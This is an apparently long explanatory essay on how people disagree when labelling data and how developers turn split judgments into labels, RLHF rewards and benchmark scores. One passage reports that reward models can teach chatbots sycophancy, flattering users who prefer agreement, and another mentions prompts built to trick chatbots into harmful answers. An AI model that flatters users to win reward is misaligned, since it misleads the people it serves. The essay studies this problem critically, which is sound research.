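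Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't represent the range of opinion in their profession. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations, based on five real datasets of ratings, which suggest that capturing the range of human opinion generally takes more than ten raters per item. The small panel mainly limits what can be concluded from the three outlooks, because each belongs to one person. It affects the main finding less, since this much disagreement among even three qualified people shows that a qualification and a rubric don't guarantee agreement.

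The psychiatrists also judged isolated replies to people who didn't exist. In practice they would know a patient's history and see how the patient reacted. One psychiatrist reported having to imagine who was receiving each reply, and said a colleague might imagine someone else.

Psychiatrists don't always agree about real patients either. Jafari and colleagues cite the field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. These kappas can't be compared directly with an ICC for a score, but the highest show that psychiatrists can agree well on some questions. The harm ratings are partly forecasts, and Jafari and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgments of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance. When forecasts are that uncertain, experts can disagree about harm even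 if they share the same values.

### When the same person judges twice

None of the psychiatrists rated a reply twice, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Occasion noise could explain many of the smaller differences that look like differences in outlook, though it can't explain C's 332 scores of 2.

The experts who scored business proposals for Lin and colleagues rescored some of them about three months later. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. The researchers don't report how many scores they compared, but it could be as few as eight, because the percentages correspond to 3, 3 and 2 out of 8. The result is a good reason to run a larger test, but it is weak evidence of how stable experts' scores are in general.

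*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) provides much more evidence. Its 25 annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in invented dialogues aimed at adolescents. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then 174 or 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

Each annotator's labels from the two rounds agreed with an average alpha of 0.44, compared with about 0.32 between different annotators. Disagreement relative to chance is 1 minus alpha, or 0.56 for the same person and 0.68 for different people, so the annotators disagreed with themselves about 80% as much as they disagreed with one another. Much of the variation would have appeared with a single annotator, and a developer who looked only at the 0.32 could overestimate how much these people's views of social influence differed.

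Annotators kept about 75% of their "flattery" labels but only 41% of those for "liking", a vaguer category that they often replaced with a more specific technique. Markiewicz and colleagues see this as a sign that the annotators were learning, which would make some of the inconsistency an improvement.

Two further results are offered as evidence of learning. Experts described more of the possible consequences of giving in to the influence, and a language model did slightly better after seeing examples from the second round. With 30 examples, the overlap between its labels and the annotators' labels for other dialogues rose from 0.521 to 0.536, where 1 is a perfect match. But the same annotators had produced the labels the model had to match, so the improvement could mean that they had become better at recognising influence, or only that they had settled into shared habits.

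The annotators' average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5, while agreement between them hardly changed. Feeling sure is weak evidence of being right, as Kahneman found when he assessed officer candidates.

People can be much steadier on other tasks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, then showed them some pairs again after a delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. But different annotators' ratings of the same pairs for meaning had a correlation of just 0.45, so the annotators probably differ from one another in stable ways, which would be level or pattern noise.

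A judge's labels can change systematically over time. For *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert read three Sumerian myths on occasions months apart, each time dividing them into segments and giving every segment one of seven labels. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time and applied the labels in much the same order, but started the sequence one step earlier or later. An ordinary agreement score would count nearly all of these labels as changed, even though the expert's idea of how the story develops had stayed almost the same.

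The time between two people's judgments may matter as well. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found a kappa of 0.98 for 901 tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of each other, and about 0.65 for tweets labelled more than a day apart. The annotators' standards may have drifted between sessions, but tiredness or haste could also explain the drop, because the long gaps were mostly in later batches, when the annotators were under more academic pressure. A kappa of 0.98 is also so high for sentiment labels that the annotators may have been working side by side.

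### Changing one's mind about a moral question

Moral judgments raise a further problem because a changed answer may result from careful thought. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Participants compared 60 pairs in each session. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features reordered and the patients sometimes on opposite sides of the screen.

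The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would have a rate of about 35% over six to ten repetitions, so 20% is high. The rate for the public may be higher, because the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or dropped out early.

People answered most consistently when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They changed their answers more when the features were evenly balanced, when they took more features into account, and when they thought for longer. This pattern fits people wavering on hard cases and is evidence against carelessness as the main explanation.

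Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, then used a formula much like kappa to measure how closely each person's models agreed across sessions. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew. Some people came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a developer should use their later answers, or they may have got tired of reading about eight features, which would make the earlier answers better. It's impossible to tell which from the choices alone, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons.

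The difference affects how well an AI system can perform. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. Better engineering would not let a model predict answers that a person gives differently each time.

Researchers can also deliberately change the conditions of judgment. For *An investigation of supervised machine learning models for predicting drivers' ethical decisions*, Singh, Murzello and colleagues showed clips from a driving simulator to 204 North Americans aged 18–30 or 65 and over, and modelled their decisions under different amounts of time pressure. If a driver would choose one action in a hurry and another after reflection, a car company has to decide whether it wants a car to act as people do or as they think they should, and measuring either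 choice more precisely can't settle that.

### Annotators' backgrounds

Age, culture or profession might explain why people's judgments differ from one another's, but not why one person's judgments change. The best-known dataset for studying these differences between people is DICES, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023. It contains chatbot conversations that many people from different demographic groups rated for safety. According to Jafari and colleagues, the raters disagreed substantially, and demographic factors systematically predicted the disagreement.

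A systematic difference between groups can explain very little about individuals. Suppose 60% of older raters and 40% of younger raters call a certain joke unsafe, and the groups are the same size. A developer who hired only younger raters would get a different majority verdict from one who hired only older raters. But someone who knew only a rater's age group could guess the rater's answer correctly just 60% of the time. Age group accounts for 4% of the variation in the answers, and the other 96% is among people in the same age group.

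Markiewicz and colleagues recruited five people from each of five groups: psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each dialogue was labelled by one person from each group. The psychologists and communication experts, whom the researchers treated as the experts, agreed more with one another than the other three groups did (an alpha of about 0.39, compared with 0.29) and more with themselves (0.51, compared with 0.39). At first they also found fewer techniques per dialogue, averaging 2.06 against 2.68, but by the second round the averages were closer, at 2.29 and 2.51.

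That change suggests that some of the original difference came from unfamiliarity with the task, because three or four weeks of practice would probably not have removed so much of a lasting difference in outlook between experts and other people. Still, the overall averages could have converged even if the groups continued to apply the labels to different dialogues.

The experts may have agreed more because they are better at spotting manipulation, or because their training taught them the same definitions. An adolescent might notice pressure in a friend's message that a psychologist would miss, but the lower agreement among adolescents would still make them look like worse judges.

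Professional background can add to disagreement. Jafari and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts asked to settle disputes between ordinary annotators often introduced new disagreements based on their professional perspectives. The psychiatrists in their own study had similar qualifications but differed in specialty, theoretical orientation and years of practice (4 to 13). With only one person of each kind, the study can't show which of these differences mattered, if any.

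### Four causes of disagreement

People asked to label the emotion in the Reddit comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" gave five different answers: excitement and joy; approval and relief; admiration; gratitude; and approval and desire. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* takes the example from GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 comments with 28 possible labels. None of the five answers is obviously wrong. The comment is short enough to be read in several ways, and the surrounding conversation, which might have ruled some of them out, is missing.

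Disagreements have at least four causes, and each calls for a different test:

| Cause | Example | Test | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater overlooks a dangerous dose in a long reply | Point out the sentence | The rater changes the score |
| Ambiguous case | A comment could express relief or gratitude | Spell out each reading and ask about it separately | Raters agree on each reading |
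| Missing context | Raters imagine different users | Describe the user and ask again | The scores move closer together |
| Different standards | One rater requires a disclaimer and another doesn't | Ask each rater to apply the other's rule | They agree on what each rule implies but not on which to use |

Ambiguity and missing context are easy to confuse. If the rest of the Reddit conversation showed that a long-delayed parcel had arrived, the raters might all choose relief, which would mean they had lacked context. But if the writer felt several things at once, the comment would remain ambiguous however much the raters knew.

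The Hindustan Times gives an example of reviewers applying different standards. A chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer marks the answer correct because everything in it is true, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it could miss the deadline. Both have read the answer properly and know the same facts, so someone has to decide whether the label should mean "contains no false statements" or "lets a citizen apply in time".

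Repeating the judgments helps to narrow down the cause of disagreement. Careless errors should be scattered across cases and often disappear the second time. Ambiguity should make nearly all judges inconsistent on the same few cases, as with the evenly balanced kidney patients. Judges with different standards should each be consistent but differ from one another in the same direction each time, as with the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries. A judge who has misunderstood the scale would also be consistent, so researchers should ask judges what they mean by each score before attributing a gap to values.

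These tests need a control group, because people change some of their answers when someone asks them again. Cases chosen for disagreement tend to show less of it the second time, even if nothing has changed. Suppose psychiatrists disagree about 100 replies. Researchers describe the user for 50 of them and only repeat the question for the other 50. If the psychiatrists now agree on 30 of the replies with a description and 12 of those without, the description probably resolved about 18 disagreements, not 30. For the 20 described replies still in dispute, the researchers could ask each psychiatrist to apply the others' rules.

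## How disagreeing judgments become labels and training signals

Pointing out an error or describing the user resolves some disagreements, but a developer still has to turn the rest into something a system can learn from. Suppose three annotators judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. A and B call it harmful, and C calls it safe. The usual methods turn these three votes into very different labels:

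| Method | Resulting label | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmful | There is one right answer, and all annotators are equally good at finding it |
| Estimating error rates | For example, an 11% chance that the reply is harmful | There is one right answer, and annotators differ in how they go wrong |
| Adjudication | Whatever a discussion or a further expert decides | There is one right answer, and more thought or expertise will reveal it |
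| Soft label | 67% harmful, 33% safe | The spread of opinion is the target |
| Jury learning | Depends on the jury | The answer depends on whose view should count |

### Majority vote and averaging

Majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) notes that this assumes all annotators are equally reliable. Majority vote works well when annotators are usually right and make different mistakes. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right another 38.4% (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single annotator.

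Members of most panels make some mistakes in common and others independently. Suppose one X-ray in ten has a fracture that every radiologist misses, radiologists make independent mistakes on the rest, and each is right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of three would be right about 87% of the time, and no panel, however large, could do better than 90%. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* describes a real dataset in which annotators looking for names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones.

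Some developers leave out disputed cases. ImageNet, a large image dataset, kept an image only if enough of its paid annotators agreed on what it showed, according to Högberg and colleagues. This makes the labels more consistent, but a system trained and tested on them is exposed to few borderline images, so its score is weak evidence of how it handles them.

When annotators give scores, developers usually average them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average will be:

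Reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one judge's scores and k is the number of judges, assumed to be equally reliable and to err independently. For the psychiatrists' active-listening scores, where r was 0.30, the formula gives a reliability of 0.56 (0.90/1.60) for the average of three judges' scores and 0.81 for the average of ten.

Averaging removes only what differs between judges, so a mistake they share remains. Suppose raters' shared impression of a reply correlates at 0.5 with its accuracy, because long replies also impress them. The correlation between their average score and accuracy is then 0.5 times the square root of that score's reliability. With the reliabilities above, that gives 0.27 for one rater, 0.38 for three and 0.45 for ten. Averaging a thousand raters would make the score almost perfectly reliable, but its correlation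 with accuracy still wouldn't exceed 0.5.

### Estimating each judge's errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records in which several doctors may have written down different answers to the same question. Their model estimates how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake, even when nobody knows the patient's true answer. In outline, it works like this:

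1. Give every case a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each judge's answers with these labels to estimate the judge's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each label is for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example with numbers that fit the three annotators above. One reply in five is harmful, and the annotators have these habits:

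| Annotator | Calls a harmful reply harmful | Calls a safe reply harmful | Vote on this reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| B | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| C | 90% | 20% | Safe |

Of 10,000 replies, 2,000 are harmful. About 98 of those would get this pattern of votes (2,000 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10), and 768 of the 8,000 safe replies would get it too (8,000 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80). The chance that this reply is harmful is therefore 98 in 866, or 11%, although two of the three annotators said it was. A and B flag so many safe replies that their votes are weak evidence. Even if half of all replies were harmful, the chance would be only 34%.

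The model can also discount careless annotators. If someone clicks "harmful" 90% of the time regardless of the reply, their votes have no effect on the result. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowdsourced labels of word meanings, with up to 25 annotators per sentence. It gave confident labels for most sentences, even for words that trained annotators had often disagreed on, and the crowdsourced data cost less than half as much. But that confidence depends on the model's assumptions. If several annotators share a misconception, the model can overestimate their accuracy because they agree.

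A developer can reduce this risk by supplying some answers from outside the crowd. *VGGSounder* (2025), an audio-visual dataset, fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used it for initial estimates of each annotator's errors. More complicated models don't always outperform majority vote, though. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites studies in which majority vote did better with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators because it avoided fitting noise.

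A bigger problem arises when the question has no single right answer. If C has a different sense of humour and finds a joke harmless, the model counts the difference as C's error. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which a statistical model treats cultural differences as random errors.

### Settling disagreements by discussion

Adjudication means resolving a disagreement through discussion or by asking another expert. It has an advantage over any vote because one person with good evidence can persuade the rest. If A and B misread 5 micrograms as 5 milligrams, C can point to the line, and they will probably change their answers.

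When experts discuss a disagreement and nobody has overlooked anything, the resulting label may depend on who is most senior or most persuasive. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should treat an adjudicator's label as one more expert's opinion, since another adjudicator might have chosen differently. When two doctors disagree about a mammogram and a third takes one side, the dataset may show a single label even though the experts split two to one. The argument applies less well to an adjudicator who orders a biopsy than to one who looks at the same image, because the biopsy adds evidence that neither doctor had.

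### Keeping the votes as a soft label

A soft label records the share of votes for each answer, here 67% harmful and 33% safe. During training, a system pays a penalty that depends on how well its predicted probabilities fit the label. The usual penalty is called cross-entropy:

Penalty = −(share voting harmful × ln(predicted chance of harmful)) − (share voting safe × ln(predicted chance of safe))

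If the label is simply "harmful", the penalty is 0.01 for a system that predicts a 99% chance of harm and 0.41 for one that predicts 67%, so training pushes the system towards certainty. With the soft label, the penalty is 1.54 for predicting 99% and 0.64, the lowest possible, for predicting 67%.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target. They trained small classifiers on either the majority answer (a hard label) or the full distribution (a soft label) for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and recognising ambiguous pictures. Soft labels raised accuracy against the majority answer from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task and did not change it significantly on the others. They also brought predictions closer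 to the annotators' distribution on all three tasks. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in distance of 32%, but their detailed results show reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

Collecting several votes can also correct wrong labels, so studies of this kind may credit soft labels with an improvement that corrected majority labels would also have produced. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of correcting labels from the effect of using soft labels. They had 480 people judge images of digits, about six people per image, by answering whether the image could be a 0, a 1 and so on, with "unsure" as a possible answer. They then trained networks on the original labels, the new majority labels or soft labels.

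On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, the best of three small networks matched the original label 72% of the time after training on the original labels, 70% after training on the new majority labels, and 74–75% after training on soft labels. Pavlovic and colleagues consider the gain in accuracy less important than the effect on confidence. On difficult images, the networks trained on soft labels showed uncertainty more like people's. This is useful, but it is close to what training on soft labels directly optimizes for.

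The 67% in a soft label is the share of these annotators who call the reply harmful, while the 11% from the error-rate model is the chance that it is harmful. If the annotators were checking for a dangerous dose, a soft label would train the system to treat a reply that is probably safe as suspect. If they were saying whether a joke offended them, the share would be the right thing to measure, although three people are too few for a good estimate. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could reflect different standards or one person's misreading.

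### Choosing whose votes count

A soft label depends on who happened to vote. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that lets a developer choose who votes. The system first learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their votes and combines the results into a verdict.

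Suppose 80% of recently bereaved annotators and 30% of the others would call a joke harmful. A jury of 12 with two bereaved members would cast 4.6 votes for "harmful" on average, and the joke would usually pass. If the jury instead had eight bereaved members and everyone's opinions stayed the same, the average would be 7.6 votes, and the joke would usually fail.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for detecting toxic comments. The share of non-white people was 2.9 times as large in these juries as among the original dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. Their system predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one answer for everyone.

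The jurors' votes are still predictions, and if a dataset contains only a few bereaved annotators, there is little data for predicting how bereaved jurors would vote. Jury learning also leaves the developer to decide who belongs on the jury. Bereaved people are the obvious jurors for jokes that might hurt them, but judging whether a dose is dangerous requires jurors who are good at spotting dangerous doses, whatever their backgrounds.

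### Turning comparisons into a reward

To train a chatbot, developers often show annotators two replies and ask which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these comparisons in two stages. First, developers train a reward model to give each reply a score that predicts people's choices. Then they train the chatbot to write replies that score highly, while keeping it fairly close to its original behaviour.

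The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry formula, in which u(a) is the score of reply a:

Chance that a person prefers a to b = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

If the scores are equal, an annotator has a 50% chance of choosing a. If a's score is 1.1 higher, the chance is about 75%, because e^1.1 is about 3 and 3/(3 + 1) is 0.75. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible.

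The formula describes one person whose choices are somewhat random, but developers apply it to crowds. If 75% of annotators choose reply a, they may all slightly prefer it, or three quarters may love it while the rest hate it. The reward model gives the same scores either way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that the method also assumes that people have a preference about each pair and that the task measures it properly.

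A reward model can also predict people's choices well and still train a chatbot to behave badly. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model gives agreement a higher score and the chatbot learns to flatter, a problem known as sycophancy. Hiring more raters would not help if they share this preference.

### One reward for two groups

When people want different things, a single reward can favour the majority's preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model has no information about who made each comparison, so it learns to score replies lower when they include information about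 the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model of this kind ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies comes up equally often. Suppose 60 of 100 students are from high-income families. They like essay tips alone best, then tips with a note about the grant, then information about the grant alone. The other 40 like tips with a note best, then the grant alone, then tips alone. The replies win these shares of their comparisons:

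| Reply | Against tips alone | Against tips with a note | Against grant alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips alone | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tips with a note | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Grant alone | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Tips with a note earn the highest reward, although 60% of students prefer tips alone. A single reward can therefore favour a compromise over the majority's first choice. But if the developer leaves out the reply about the grant alone, tips alone win by 60 to 40. Tips alone also win if 80% of users are high-income students, averaging 80% against 60% for tips with a note.

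The comparisons don't record how much each student cares. A low-income student who misses the note might lose a place at college, while a high-income student would spend only a few seconds reading it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use such comparisons to identify the reply with the greatest average benefit. They also warn that giving extra weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous, because people with those preferences may have extreme views.

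Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 high-income students claimed to prefer the grant alone to tips with a note, the average for tips with a note would fall to 40%, and tips alone would win.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that RLHF in effect trains a chatbot to please a "mythical user". To measure how badly this can serve real users, they calculate distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average benefit to the average benefit a method achieves. RLHF's distortion depends on β, which measures how closely people's choices follow their preferences. When β is large, the distortion is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β if training must keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour.

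An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Its distortion is about β/2, and no method can guarantee less if each user makes only one comparison. This guarantee covers the worst case, so another method may still do better in a particular case. In the example, the reply that gives only tips beats both other replies, so Nash learning would choose it if it could pick any reply, and the low-income students would not hear about the grant.

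### Rewards that keep the disagreement

Some developers reduce several votes on a pair of replies to a single winner, which makes a 60–40 split look unanimous. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes the natural remedy of training on the share of votes each reply received. This preserves the split in the data, but a single score per reply still has to combine the preferences of voters who disagreed.

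Siththaranjan and colleagues instead have the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply. They tested this on data that mixed comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, without labelling which was which. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Using the low end of each reply's predicted range as its score reduced this to 13% in one version and 20% in another. The models' accuracy at recognising helpful replies fell from 68% to 66%.

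Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models whose preferences split in the same proportions as the annotators'. For the college chatbot, one reward model (weighted 60%) could rank replies as the high-income students do, and another (weighted 40%) as the low-income students do. Developers would train a separate chatbot on each. They could then show users answers from both, let users choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights.

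The method works without identifying the annotators, but anonymous data can't show which groups exist. An even split on every pair of replies could come from two equal camps with opposite rankings or from people spread evenly across every possible ranking. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can leave out reward models with extreme preferences and still match the annotators fairly well. Leaving them out would prevent some harmful replies, but it could also exclude a small group whose unusual preference is reasonable.

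Other researchers predict each annotator's answers separately, as in jury learning. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that scored systems on predicting both the spread of labels (soft labels) and the labels of individual annotators. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) entered language models that learned from examples in the prompt (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). Combining the predictions for individual annotators produced competitive soft labels, so a developer may not need to train a special model to preserve individual views.

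### Scoring AI when experts are split

Disagreement also affects what a test score means. Elangovan and colleagues consider tests that count the majority of experts' answer as correct, and they model another expert's answers as tosses of a biased coin. If three of five experts support the majority answer in every case, a similar expert should match it about 60% of the time, while someone choosing at random between two answers would match it 50% of the time. On 100 such cases, the expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. If the experts are evenly split, the expected score is 50% for both the expert and the person choosing at random.

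They checked this with 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the answer key, and three others took the test along with AI models, including two from late 2025. These are the accuracies for recognising support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers:

| Radiologists who agreed on the key | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
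| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models were 5 to 7 points behind the radiologists on the most disputed X-rays and 26 points behind on the unanimous ones. A hospital that tested the models only on disputed X-rays could wrongly conclude that they were nearly as good as radiologists.

Some of the other results are less certain. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 scored 0.66 overall on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.68 for the radiologists. On the 162 unanimous X-rays, it scored 0.35 and they scored 0.70. But only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart according to the key, so a few different answers could have changed the scores a lot.

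Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This is good advice, although unanimous experts can still be wrong, and a system that does well on clear cases may help little with difficult ones. Their suggestion that disagreement limits machines' expected scores in the same way as experts' goes too far. Suppose 60 of 100 experts agree with the answer key in every case. A system that learned to predict the majority could match the key every time, while a typical expert would match it 60% of the time. The system would appear far better than the experts without knowing any more about medicine.

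### Whether to preserve disagreement

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that datasets should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake, because it reflects the variety of human values. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors. They want developers to recruit annotators who represent the people a system will serve, and to publish each annotator's answers instead of only the combined label.

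Munir and colleagues, who reviewed 346 papers on data annotation, add that some agreement is artificial. Annotators on crowdsourcing platforms report that clients may refuse to pay for answers that depart from the instructions, so workers have a reason to give the answer they think the client wants. The review also describes a study of tweets from Chicago in which community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. Munir and colleagues say the students underestimated aggression, but also attribute the community members' answers to a wish to protect their neighbourhoods. The community members may have recognised threats that the students missed or preferred to be cautious. A majority label would hide the difference between the groups, so no one could investigate it.

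However, many decisions need a single answer. A moderator has to remove a comment or leave it up, and Xu and colleagues accept that a court has to issue one ruling. They suggest that AI systems record dissenting opinions alongside the decision, as courts do. Gordon and colleagues note a related problem with soft labels. A moderator who knows that 40% of annotators would call a comment toxic still doesn't know who objects, why, or what to do about it.

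The two positions are easier to reconcile when the label and the decision are separate. Suppose 30% of annotators call a joke harmful. A bereavement service might block any joke that more than 20% of annotators object to, while a comedy site might set its limit at 60%. Both can use the same data if the developer keeps the votes. If the developer kept only the majority label, "safe", the bereavement service couldn't tell that 30% had objected. Keeping the votes doesn't settle who should set the limit, and collecting enough of them to be useful costs money.

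The case for preserving disagreement is weaker when the question is factual. If three of ten pharmacists say that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, their dissent is a good reason to check the dose. Once someone has checked it, the label should record whether the dose was dangerous, even if the developer keeps the votes to see which pharmacists were right.

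## How judgments are checked without an answer key

Anyone can look up a disputed drug dose, but no reference book lists which patients will get worse tonight or which jokes are cruel. A developer without an answer key can still test the judges on similar questions with known answers, wait for the outcome, compare the judges with one another, or control what they see before they judge. Checks that use less outside information are more likely to miss errors that all the judges share.

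### Testing judges on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which dates from around 1990, scores experts on "seed" questions from their own field before using their forecasts. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used the method to study food-borne disease, describes the ideal seed as a question nobody can answer yet but whose answer will be known later. In a study with 48 experts, one seed was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained Salmonella, and the answer was 200 (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*).

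Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes the usual procedure:

1. For each seed, the expert gives a low number, a middle number and a high number. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
2. The three numbers mark off four ranges. The researcher counts how often the truth falls in each. For a well-calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
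3. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from those shares at least this much by chance.
4. The researcher multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges. The product is the expert's weight, and experts below a cut-off get no weight.
5. The researcher combines the experts' forecasts on the real questions using these weights.

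The calibration score comes from this statistic, which the researcher compares with a chi-squared distribution:

Statistic = 2 × the sum over the four ranges of count × ln(count / expected count)

With 20 seeds, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 gets a statistic of 1.8 and a score of 0.62. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might have counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, which give a statistic of 12.4 and a score of 0.006. She then gets about a hundredth of the other expert's weight, unless her ranges are much more informative.

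Cooke and colleagues tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seeds. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seeds and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts did better because their ranges were narrower, although they were slightly less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54. To test whether luck explained why some experts did better than others, they also shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. The probability of chance producing differences as large as the real ones was about one in a million or less.

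Much of the benefit comes from asking experts how unsure they are. For the beef question, averaging the experts' middle numbers gave 533, while combining their full ranges gave a middle value close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across 570 questions, averaging the middle numbers typically produced 1.46 times the error of combining the ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error of combining them with performance weights.

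The calibration score assumes that each seed is a separate test. Calleo examines what happens when one surprise affects several seeds. In a study of political violence, for example, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in different world regions in 2016. Suppose an expert would have had perfect counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1, but an unexpected worldwide surge in attacks pushes four true values above her high numbers. Her counts become 1, 9, 5 and 5, and her score falls from 1 to 0.017, although her only mistake was failing to foresee the surge.

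In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on the usual score, when only 5% should. In 45 published studies, 75.1% of 453 experts scored below 0.05. If shared surprises had halved the information in the seed questions, 52.5% would still look badly calibrated. Calleo's corrected scores are fairer to individual experts, but they did not improve the combined forecasts in the simulations.

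Seed questions also have to resemble the real questions, because an expert who is good at one part of a job may be poor at another. Whether a joke is cruel cannot be a seed question, but a developer could ask annotators whether bereaved users said it hurt them, and use Cooke's method to find the annotators who predict those reactions well.

### Waiting for the outcome

Forecasting tournaments score predictions once the outcomes are known. In one, the platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 93.5% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in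 spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a separate test in July 2026.

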